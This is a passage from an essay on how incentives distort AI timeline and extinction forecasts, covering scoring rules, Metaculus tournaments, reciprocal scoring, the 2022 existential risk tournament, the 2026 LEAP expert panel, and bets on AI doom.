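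Anonymity also prevents readers from checking whether a respondent trains large AI models or works on something unrelated, and whether they own shares in an AI company. An organiser could publish each person's field and type of employer beside the code number, as long as the groups were large enough. In a group of only seven forecasters, colleagues might recognise who gave an unusual answer.

Anonymous forecasts also tend to come without arguments, since a detailed explanation can reveal who wrote it. This is a serious loss for readers of AGI forecasts, because they can't check the forecasts against outcomes instead.

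### Testing the same people with and without names

A direct test would have to collect named and anonymous forecasts from the same people, at the same time and with the same wording. Marinovic and colleagues proposed a similar test for economists, which would compare the forecasts of people who belong to both the anonymous survey and a named one. But if those people submit the same figures to both, the comparison will show no difference, whether or not the figures reflect their actual beliefs.

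For AI, an organiser could ask each expert ten new questions and tell them beforehand which five answers, chosen at random for each person, will appear under their name. Asking the same question twice, once named and once anonymously, would be less useful because people like to be consistent. The experts would have to trust the promise of secrecy, and they couldn't have already published a view on any of the questions.

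Publicity would be causing herding if experts' answers were closer to the consensus when they expected to be named, exaggeration if the answers were further away, and partisan bias if they shifted in one direction. Comparing two separate groups would need many more people. If dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 2.1 years, so a shift of less than about four years could easily be chance. The test compares forecasts with each other, so nobody would have to wait for AGI to get a result. The organiser could also include some questions that resolve within a year, to test whether people forecast more accurately when their names are attached.

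## How Metaculus scores forecasts of uncertain dates

Anonymity can remove a reason to misreport, but it doesn't reward accuracy. Forecasting websites try to do that by scoring forecasts. On Metaculus, anyone can answer public questions, including some about AI, and most forecasters compete for points and medals instead of money. The site uses a proper scoring rule, so forecasters should get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

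This works only if forecasters care equally about their score in every outcome. Often they care more about their score in one outcome, because it would attract more attention or bring their points sooner.

### When "yes" counts more than "no"

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster cares w times as much about the penalty when the event happens, the expected penalty is:

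w × p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The best report is the value of q at which a small change no longer reduces this penalty, so its derivative is zero:

−2wp(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 0

Solving for q gives:

best report = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

When w is 1, the best report is p. Otherwise, the forecaster should multiply the odds implied by p by w. For example, a belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a forecaster who cares nine times as much about "yes" as about "no" should report even odds, or 50%.

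| Honest forecast | Best report if w = ½ | Best report if w = 2 | Best report if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 91% |

Replacing the Brier score with another proper rule doesn't remove the bias. A forecaster with belief p who gives their score w times as much weight when the answer is "yes" (w > 1) has the same incentives as an unbiased forecaster with belief wp / (wp + 1 − p), so any proper rule rewards them both for reporting that number.

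### Attention that comes only after disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public mostly examines forecasts after an extreme event. Newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. After an earthquake killed 309 people around the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

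If people check forecasts only after disasters, w is effectively infinite, and the best strategy is to always predict disaster. Skilled forecasters then look worse than alarmists, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

Lerch and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, which had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The well-informed forecaster could foresee a third of the variance. The uninformed one always forecast 0, and the extremist added 2.5 to the well-informed forecast every time:

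| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecasts best in the cases people remember, despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. When outcomes are highly predictable, the extremist loses this advantage because a well-informed forecaster can also predict the extreme ones, but disasters caused by AI are probably not that predictable.

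It is fairer to select cases by what the forecaster said than by what happened. For example, a reader could collect every AI disaster that a commentator called likely and count how many occurred. To focus on extremes without rewarding alarmism, an organiser could ask every year for the probability that growth will fall below −3%, and score the answers in normal years as well as in recessions. Lerch and colleagues tested scoring rules built on this principle, and the rules again ranked the well-informed forecaster first.

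The weight w can also fall below 1. A forecaster whose readers would mock a false alarm but forgive a failure to warn has an incentive to report too low a probability. For extinction, w is zero because nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

### Points that arrive sooner

Many questions about AI can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the deadline. A forecaster who says AGI will arrive before 2040 might be rewarded in 2030, while one who says it won't has to wait until 2040. Forecasters who prefer early rewards will therefore care more about their score if AGI arrives before the deadline than if it doesn't.

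Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a forecaster who admitted to thinking this way. The question, on the site CSET-Foretell, was whether the American government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under competition law by January 2025. The forecaster, who ranked in the site's top 1%, commented that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, and that a "no" would take years to resolve, by which time "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

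Hoga and Lehmann (2026) work out the general effect in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob play a best-of-three series and Alice has won the first match. If the remaining matches are even, she has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second match and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, so the honest forecast that she wins the series is 75%. Bob can win the series only in the third match.

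Let r be the extra value that a forecaster puts on being scored after the second match instead of the third. The weight on "yes" is then:

w = 1 + r × (probability that a "yes" comes early)

Two-thirds of Alice's chance of winning comes from the second match, so if r is 20%, w is about 1.13 and the best report is 77%. If the question is whether Bob will win, only a "no" can come early, and the best report falls from 25% to 23%. A forecaster with the same beliefs therefore expects the best score by exaggerating the chance of an event that can happen early and understating the chance of one that can be ruled out early but can't happen early. When an early "yes" and an early "no" are both possible, the direction of the bias depends on which the forecaster considers more likely to come soon.

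The bias can be much larger for distant dates. Suppose a forecaster knows that an event will happen within 20 years and considers every date equally likely. The honest probability that it will happen by year t is then t/20. If the forecaster discounts future rewards at a continuous rate r, a reward in year t is worth e^(−rt) as much as one today. The best strategy is to weight each date by this value, which gives:

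reported probability by year t = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−20r))

With 5% discounting, the reported probability by year 10 is 0.393/0.632, or about 62%, instead of an honest 50%:

| | Honest | 5% discounting | 10% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by year 5 | 25% | 35% | 46% |
| Probability by year 10 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Probability by year 15 | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Median | 10 years | 7.6 years | 5.7 years |

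A forecaster with infinite impatience would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

Hoga and Lehmann argue that the same incentive affects anyone whose forecast can be proved right sooner than wrong. A commentator who predicts an early breakthrough will look insightful as soon as it happens, even if nobody keeps a formal score. This might partly explain why experts' forecasts of technological milestones tend to be too optimistic.

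### A formula that overweighted early answers

Even perfectly patient forecasters can have this incentive if a site's scoring handles early resolution badly. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question had been open, so a question planned to run for a year that resolved after two weeks counted as much as one that ran the full year.

Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year, and a forecaster can report zero and score perfectly from then on. The first two weeks therefore make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. So w is 26, and the best initial report is 2.6 / (2.6 + 0.9), or 74%.

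The solution is to give each day the same weight whether or not the question resolves early. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw. It had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, but the other participants voted against correcting it.

Metaculus changed how it treated early answers in October 2016, according to its *New scoring system* (2016). Hoga and Lehmann's study of the site covers questions from 2015 to 2024, so the earlier, flawed formula probably can't explain most of what they found.

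### What Metaculus forecasters did

Hoga and Lehmann compared the calibration of Metaculus forecasts on two kinds of question. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand after reading their rules. Of these, 775 had fixed dates, such as whether the winner of the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics would break the Olympic record, and 798 could resolve early only as "yes", such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term.

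The analysis left out questions whose deadlines were still in the future. In August 2024, a question about whether something would happen by 2030 could have had an answer only if the event had already happened, so its answer would have been yes. Including such questions would have made honest forecasts look too low.

The main analysis used 215,581 forecasts by 202 people who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind. Events they gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if their dates were fixed, and 17.1% of the time if they could happen early.

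The two kinds of question covered different mixes of subjects. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts with fixed dates but only 3% of those with uncertain dates. If people were better at forecasting elections, fixed-date forecasts would look better for that reason alone. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 subject labels to give more weight to forecasts on subjects that were rare for their kind of question. They also compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question, in case the two kinds attracted different people.

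Neither control made much difference. These are the average forecasts implied by their fitted lines:

| How often the events happened | Forecast, fixed date | Forecast, could happen early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

Many people updated their forecasts repeatedly, but using only each person's first or last forecast on a question gave similar results. Hoga and Lehmann calculate that if the forecasts on early-resolving questions had been as well calibrated as the others, their Brier scores would have been at least 3.5% better.

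By their calculations, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below one in a thousand. As with the *Business Week* forecasts, the evidence is weaker than this suggests because many of the forecasts concern the same outcomes.

### Impatience or a mistaken belief

A cognitive bias could also produce the gap. People may sincerely overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as resignations and invasions, and these events can also happen at any time.

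Hoga and Lehmann doubt this because the bias seemed to reverse in a small number of questions that asked whether something would not happen. Forecasts on those questions tended to be too low. But a sincere mistake could also cause this reversal, since someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall will also underestimate the chance that it will survive.

Better evidence comes from 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these were lower than on comparable fixed-date questions, as expected if forecasters are impatient. A taste for drama wouldn't explain why people underestimated a team's chances. However, the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about competitions.

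Impatience probably explains only part of the gap. Turning an honest 17.1% into 25% takes a w of about 1.6, or about 1.5 after allowing for the smaller error on fixed-date questions. The forecasts looked only 227 days ahead on average. Even if every "yes" had brought the points forward by that long, a discount rate of 5% a year would give a w of just 1.03. Producing the whole gap would take a rate of more than 80% a year. People may be that impatient for points on a website, but it seems less likely.

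Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their study understates the incentive to exaggerate, because people like to be honest and may not understand how the scoring works. An experiment could test whether impatience causes the exaggeration by giving some forecasters their points as soon as an event happens and others only at the deadline. If it does, only the first group should exaggerate.

The study is also limited as evidence about AI timelines. Only about 3% of the forecasts on early-resolving questions concerned AI, and half of all the forecasts had horizons of less than four months. In theory, the bias should grow with the horizon, which would make forecast dates for AGI much too early. But points that forecasters may receive in 2045 might not motivate anyone, and forecasters who don't care about their score have no reason to distort their answers to improve it.

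### Four imperfect remedies

An organiser could make later rewards larger to compensate for the wait. If people discount by 5% a year, a reward in 20 years would have to be about 2.7 times as large as one today. But people discount at different rates, which the organiser doesn't know, so an adjustment that makes one person honest would leave another biased. The adjustment would also make the scores harder to understand.

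A simpler approach is to fix the date of the reward. Instead of asking when AGI will arrive, an organiser could ask whether it will have arrived by January 1, 2035, and award no points until then. Forecasters would receive their points at the same time whichever answer was correct, so impatience would no longer favour "yes". Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best option in most cases. However, a distant date gives forecasters little reason to make an effort, and a question about a near date doesn't cover later years. Asking about several dates recovers some of the lost detail but takes more work. Organisers also can't stop the public from praising someone whose prediction comes true early.

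Removing all rewards would remove the incentive to misreport, but also a reason to think carefully. Removing them all may not be possible, because forecasters on Metaculus seem to care about their reputations even when they aren't paid.

Finally, readers could correct the published forecasts. If w were known, they could reverse the formula:

honest forecast = q / (q + w × (1 − q))

Correcting with a w of 1.6 lowers a reported 25% to about 17%. But nobody knows the right w for a particular question, and the correction would wrongly lower honest forecasts. Forecasters who expected readers to make the correction would also have a reason to exaggerate more.

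### Why rank prizes reward extreme probabilities

A proper scoring rule can also fail to encourage honest forecasts when forecasters care about their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that someone who wants to beat a rival can typically improve their chances by reporting a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one they believe.

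*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose Ana thinks an event has an 80% chance, Ben thinks it has a 90% chance, and whoever has the better Brier score wins a prize. If both are honest, Ana wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports 95%, which she believes is too high, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%.

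Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, run by the data science website Kaggle. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen measured the incentive to misreport forecasts by simulating a tournament with five questions and prizes for the top three. One forecaster knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed against 30 others who didn't. This forecaster finished in the top three about 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two questions. The gain from distorting the forecast on a single question became much smaller after about ten questions, because luck mattered less relative to skill.

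Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. One of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising it was better not to share. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes began requiring each participant to post at least three comments after a first round with very few forecasts.

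### A lottery that makes honesty the best strategy

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random. Without randomness, if there is one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports are fixed, an entrant's report can have only four results: the entrant always wins, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. An entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must give exactly the same chance of winning.

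Their solution is to award the prize by lottery and let accuracy determine each person's chance. With n entrants:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance, which rises if they score higher than their rivals and falls if they score lower. The chances add up to 1.

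In the example, Ana's score is 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while Ben's is 0.99 or 0.19. These are her chances of winning if Ben is honest:

| Contest | Ana's report | If the event happens | If it does not | Overall, by Ana's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Best score wins | 95% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Lottery | 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
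| Lottery | 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

In the lottery, Ana does best by reporting 80%. Her report affects only her own score, and a proper scoring rule gives her the highest expected score when she reports what she believes. This holds whatever Ben reports. It also holds however much she likes risk, because she can only win the prize or not.

The disadvantage is that accuracy matters much less. Ana's chance of winning falls by only about one percentage point when she misreports. With one question and n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even the best of 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time.

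With many questions, the organiser can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize as the number of questions grows. But if one of two entrants has an average Brier score only 0.05 better than the other's, that person will win 52.5% of the lotteries on average, and will need about 1,100 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the prize.

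Questions about AI are also far from independent, because a single surprise in the pace of progress could change the answers to dozens of them. In the extreme case where every question has the same answer, more questions provide no new evidence about which forecaster is best.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that a lottery for the prize money won't stop forecasters from exaggerating to top the published scores if they value being known as the best more than they value the money. The organiser could keep the winners anonymous, but might then have to offer larger prizes.

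Some exaggeration can make a simple average of forecasts more accurate, as it did in Ana's contest over AGI dates, so an organiser who wants only a good average may not mind it. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

### How Metaculus scores and rewards forecasters now

Metaculus averages each forecaster's logarithmic score over the planned life of a question. If the question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could gain on a question like whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, the example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. The rule can disappoint people who are right early, because they get only a small score.

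Metaculus's scoring method protects patient forecasters from the flaw in Good Judgment Open's formula, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so forecasters receive them sooner if the question resolves "yes" early. The site pays prize money at a fixed time, which should reduce this bias.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes by total Peer score, which measures how much better a person did than the other forecasters. The site shares the money in proportion to the square of each positive total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* gives an example in which five people compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. The best averages 40 points a question, an equally good forecaster joins halfway through, a third averages 10, and the other two have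 negative scores. The first three have totals of 1,200, 600 and 300, so they would get about $762, $190 and $48.

Metaculus chose squaring as a compromise. Sylvain writes in *New Tournament Scoring* that sharing the money in proportion to the unsquared totals would have given everyone a very small amount. In past tournaments, the old formula gave the top forecaster an average of 41% of the prize money, and squaring would have given them 21%.

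Squaring still rewards some gambling. A certain total of 100 points gives a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 points gives an average square of 20,000. Metaculus describes the system as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That is reasonable, because luck then tends to average out and a gamble on one question adds little. The description is less reassuring for a short tournament about AI, where many answers may depend on the same developments.

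Medals depend more directly on rank. Metaculus decided to give them to the top 5% of forecasters and hoped people might put them on their résumés. Someone just below the cutoff gains more from a lucky extreme forecast than they lose from an unlucky one. In the Peer rankings, Metaculus limits the role of luck by treating anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones.

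On many tournament questions, Metaculus also hides the consensus at first, so forecasters can't just copy it. In its regular Metaculus Cup tournaments, it now sets aside part of the $5,000 in prizes for the ten best comments. A comment can win even if its prediction is wrong, which gives forecasters a reason to publish arguments they might otherwise keep from their rivals.

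## Tournaments and bets on human extinction

Metaculus can reward a correct forecast of an election, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting human extinction. If a forecaster believes extinction has probability p and reports q, the Brier penalty is q² if humanity survives, and nobody is left to impose a penalty otherwise:

expected penalty = (1 − p) × q²

This is lowest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. A bigger prize for accuracy would only strengthen the temptation to report zero.

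Reputation works much the same way. Each year that humanity survives makes people who forecast extinction look a little more foolish, and no one will be left to see it if they are right. The attention they may get when they publish can push their forecasts up, while fear of later embarrassment can push them down.

Forecasters can earn credit sooner by predicting warning signs. Suppose one person expects AI to kill everyone this century and gives an 80% chance that it will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths by 2035, while a sceptic gives it 10%. If the disaster happens, it favours the first forecast by 8 to 1. But someone who also gave the disaster 80% but thinks extinction almost impossible would earn the same credit. And a forecaster who expects a sudden catastrophe, with no smaller disasters first, has no warning sign to predict.

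### Predicting what another group will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

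Other outcomes are also stable. Suppose three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work and that careful forecasters would all reach the same answer.

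Private evidence is a harder problem, because a forecaster has no reason to use evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But much of the best evidence about AI is inside companies. If each person had a 0.1% chance of finding a piece of that evidence, the whole team would miss it 95% of the time.

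Reciprocal scoring can also cause herding. Ana's honest forecast of 2035 gives equal weight to the public date of 2040 and her own evidence of 2030. Suppose the organiser scores her against the average forecast of a large group whose members each have private evidence as good as hers. She expects their private evidence to average 2035. If they report honestly, they will each give half the weight to 2040, so she should predict an average of 2037.5. If they adjust their forecasts as she does, she should move even closer to 2040, and repeating this reasoning leads everyone to report the public date.

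Karger and colleagues' mathematical model avoids this result by assuming that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, and that they have no public evidence to begin with. Without the second assumption, herding returns. If w is the honest weight on private evidence and k is how much forecasters care about the prize relative to the truth, the weight they actually use is:

weight on private evidence = w / (1 + k(1 − w))

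With no public evidence, w is 1 and so is the result, whatever the prize. For Ana, w is 1/2:

| k | Weight on private evidence | Ana's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2035.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2036.7 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2038.0 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 2039.1 |

Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage effort. When forecasters share a lot of public evidence, as they do about AGI, large prizes will also encourage them to ignore what only they know.

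They tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, measured by Brier scores. Another competed for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group could win the same prizes only by lottery. The first two groups had almost identical median errors, and both did better than the control group. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's full range of uncertainty.

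This is good evidence that people will make an effort to match a panel of experts. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so the participants' target was tied to real outcomes. In a reciprocal tournament on extinction, each group would be predicting the forecasts of people who were only predicting theirs.

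Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how 13 policies or policy combinations would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues consider sound in hindsight. But reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

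The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring.

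By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of debate had barely changed either group's forecasts. If each group had considered the other as well informed as itself, both might have settled around 1%.

The stubbornness of the superforecasters and AI experts is evidence against strong herding between the two groups, but it doesn't show which group was right. Superforecasters had earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions over a year or two, and dramatic events usually don't happen in that time. AI experts may have entered the field because they were already worried. Each group could have been sincere and still given too little weight to the other's arguments.

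Even if someone could settle the question, an ordinary score would have given forecasters little reason to report what they believed. A forecaster who believed 3% and reported 0.38% would expect a Brier score only 0.0007 worse than if they had reported 3%.

The tournament also included short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all subjects, though, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about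 equally accurate.

The superforecasters' reputation for caution therefore deserves less weight on questions about the speed of AI progress. How much this should change an extinction estimate depends on how the forecaster reached it. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4% by giving a 20% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone this century, and a 2% chance that such an AI would do it. Faster progress might raise the first figure to 80%, and the estimate to 1.6%, about half of the experts' 3%. A mathematics competition can't settle the remaining disagreement, which would be about whether powerful AI would kill everyone.

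### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Some people would probably survive to score these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

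| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The difference between the rows isn't necessarily the effect of faster progress. Karger and colleagues had explained this problem using the example of pandemic mask rules. Governments are most likely to require masks when a disease is spreading badly, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if masks save lives. Similarly, AI may be most likely to progress rapidly if companies neglect safety, so the experts' answers may include the harm from that neglect.

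Superforecasters don't always give lower probabilities of AI harm than experts do. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the next survey, which covered benefits. The panel thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. Someone paid to praise or condemn AI would have little reason to forecast both great harm and great benefit, so these answers look more like a belief that AI will have large effects than like partisan bias.

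In April and May, the panel had also forecast AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. A headline that gives only "2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. When that chance is included, the median expert's forecasts imply even odds by about 2057.

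The panel's near-term forecasts of AI have mostly been too low. At the start of the spring survey, AI's time horizon at 80% reliability was about an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic but fairly accurate, even though the leaders gained from making them. Todd is a member of the panel and had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also lists his own failed forecasts.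 He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

Other skilled forecasters made the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. That is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single surprise, although one unexpected acceleration could explain many of the errors.

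The institute asked its panel members in mid-2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies that runs up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and the gap between the groups more than halved. Events may have persuaded the superforecasters, although the arguments in the 2022 tournament had not.

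Some of the panel's questions share a weakness with reciprocal scoring. To get answers it could later score, the institute asked members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" best described AI progress. But its report at first presented the average expert's answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

The two can differ considerably, as titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a member thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20% to do so if it isn't. The best answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. The institute corrected its wording. Karger defended such questions, arguing that they let a researcher reward even a stubborn member for accurately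 predicting what the rest of the panel will say. titotal suggests also asking for people's own beliefs, even though nobody can score those.

### Paying for doom in advance

Someone who bets on human extinction couldn't collect after winning, but the bet can work if the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known forecasters of doom. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date.

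The bet is also a 13-year loan, so its price depends on interest rates. If money grows at a real rate of r a year, meaning after inflation, the bet breaks even when the chance of doom is:

break-even chance = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet favours Yudkowsky if the chance of doom is above 35% and Caplan if it is below. At 5.5%, Caplan could double his money without betting, so he described the bet as mainly a wager that real rates would stay below 5.5%. Someone who can earn a high return on $100, or who badly needs cash, might take the pessimist's side without expecting doom.

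Caplan also has to consider whether Yudkowsky or his heirs will pay. If Caplan thinks there is a 20% chance that they won't, his break-even chance of doom at 2% interest falls from 35% to 19%.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will repay a mortgage after the world ends. Someone who could borrow $100 for 13 years at 2% would owe about $129 in 2030, instead of the $200 due under the bet, and would also owe nothing if humanity were extinct. A pessimist who can borrow at a low rate should therefore prefer a bank loan to the bet, however likely they think extinction is. This is a serious problem for using such bets to measure belief.

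Readers can't infer Yudkowsky's or Caplan's beliefs from the price of their bet. Yudkowsky warned against taking the bet as a strong statement of belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky joked that betting on doom might help prevent it.

Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that after Yudkowsky, nobody tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn. Colbourn accepted $250 and agreed to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. He had less time to use the money than Yudkowsky did, so agreeing to repay double required a stronger belief in doom.

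Greg Colbourn made a larger bet over an even shorter period. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, his opponent describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports that aims to halt AI development. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. At 2% interest over about three and three-quarter years, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of doom is 46%. If there were no chance of doom, he would need a real return of about 20% a year to break even, so high borrowing costs are a less plausible explanation for this bet than for Yudkowsky's. But he may have thought that money for PauseAI would reduce the danger, making the bet worthwhile at a lower probability of doom.

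### The Marcus and Brundage bet

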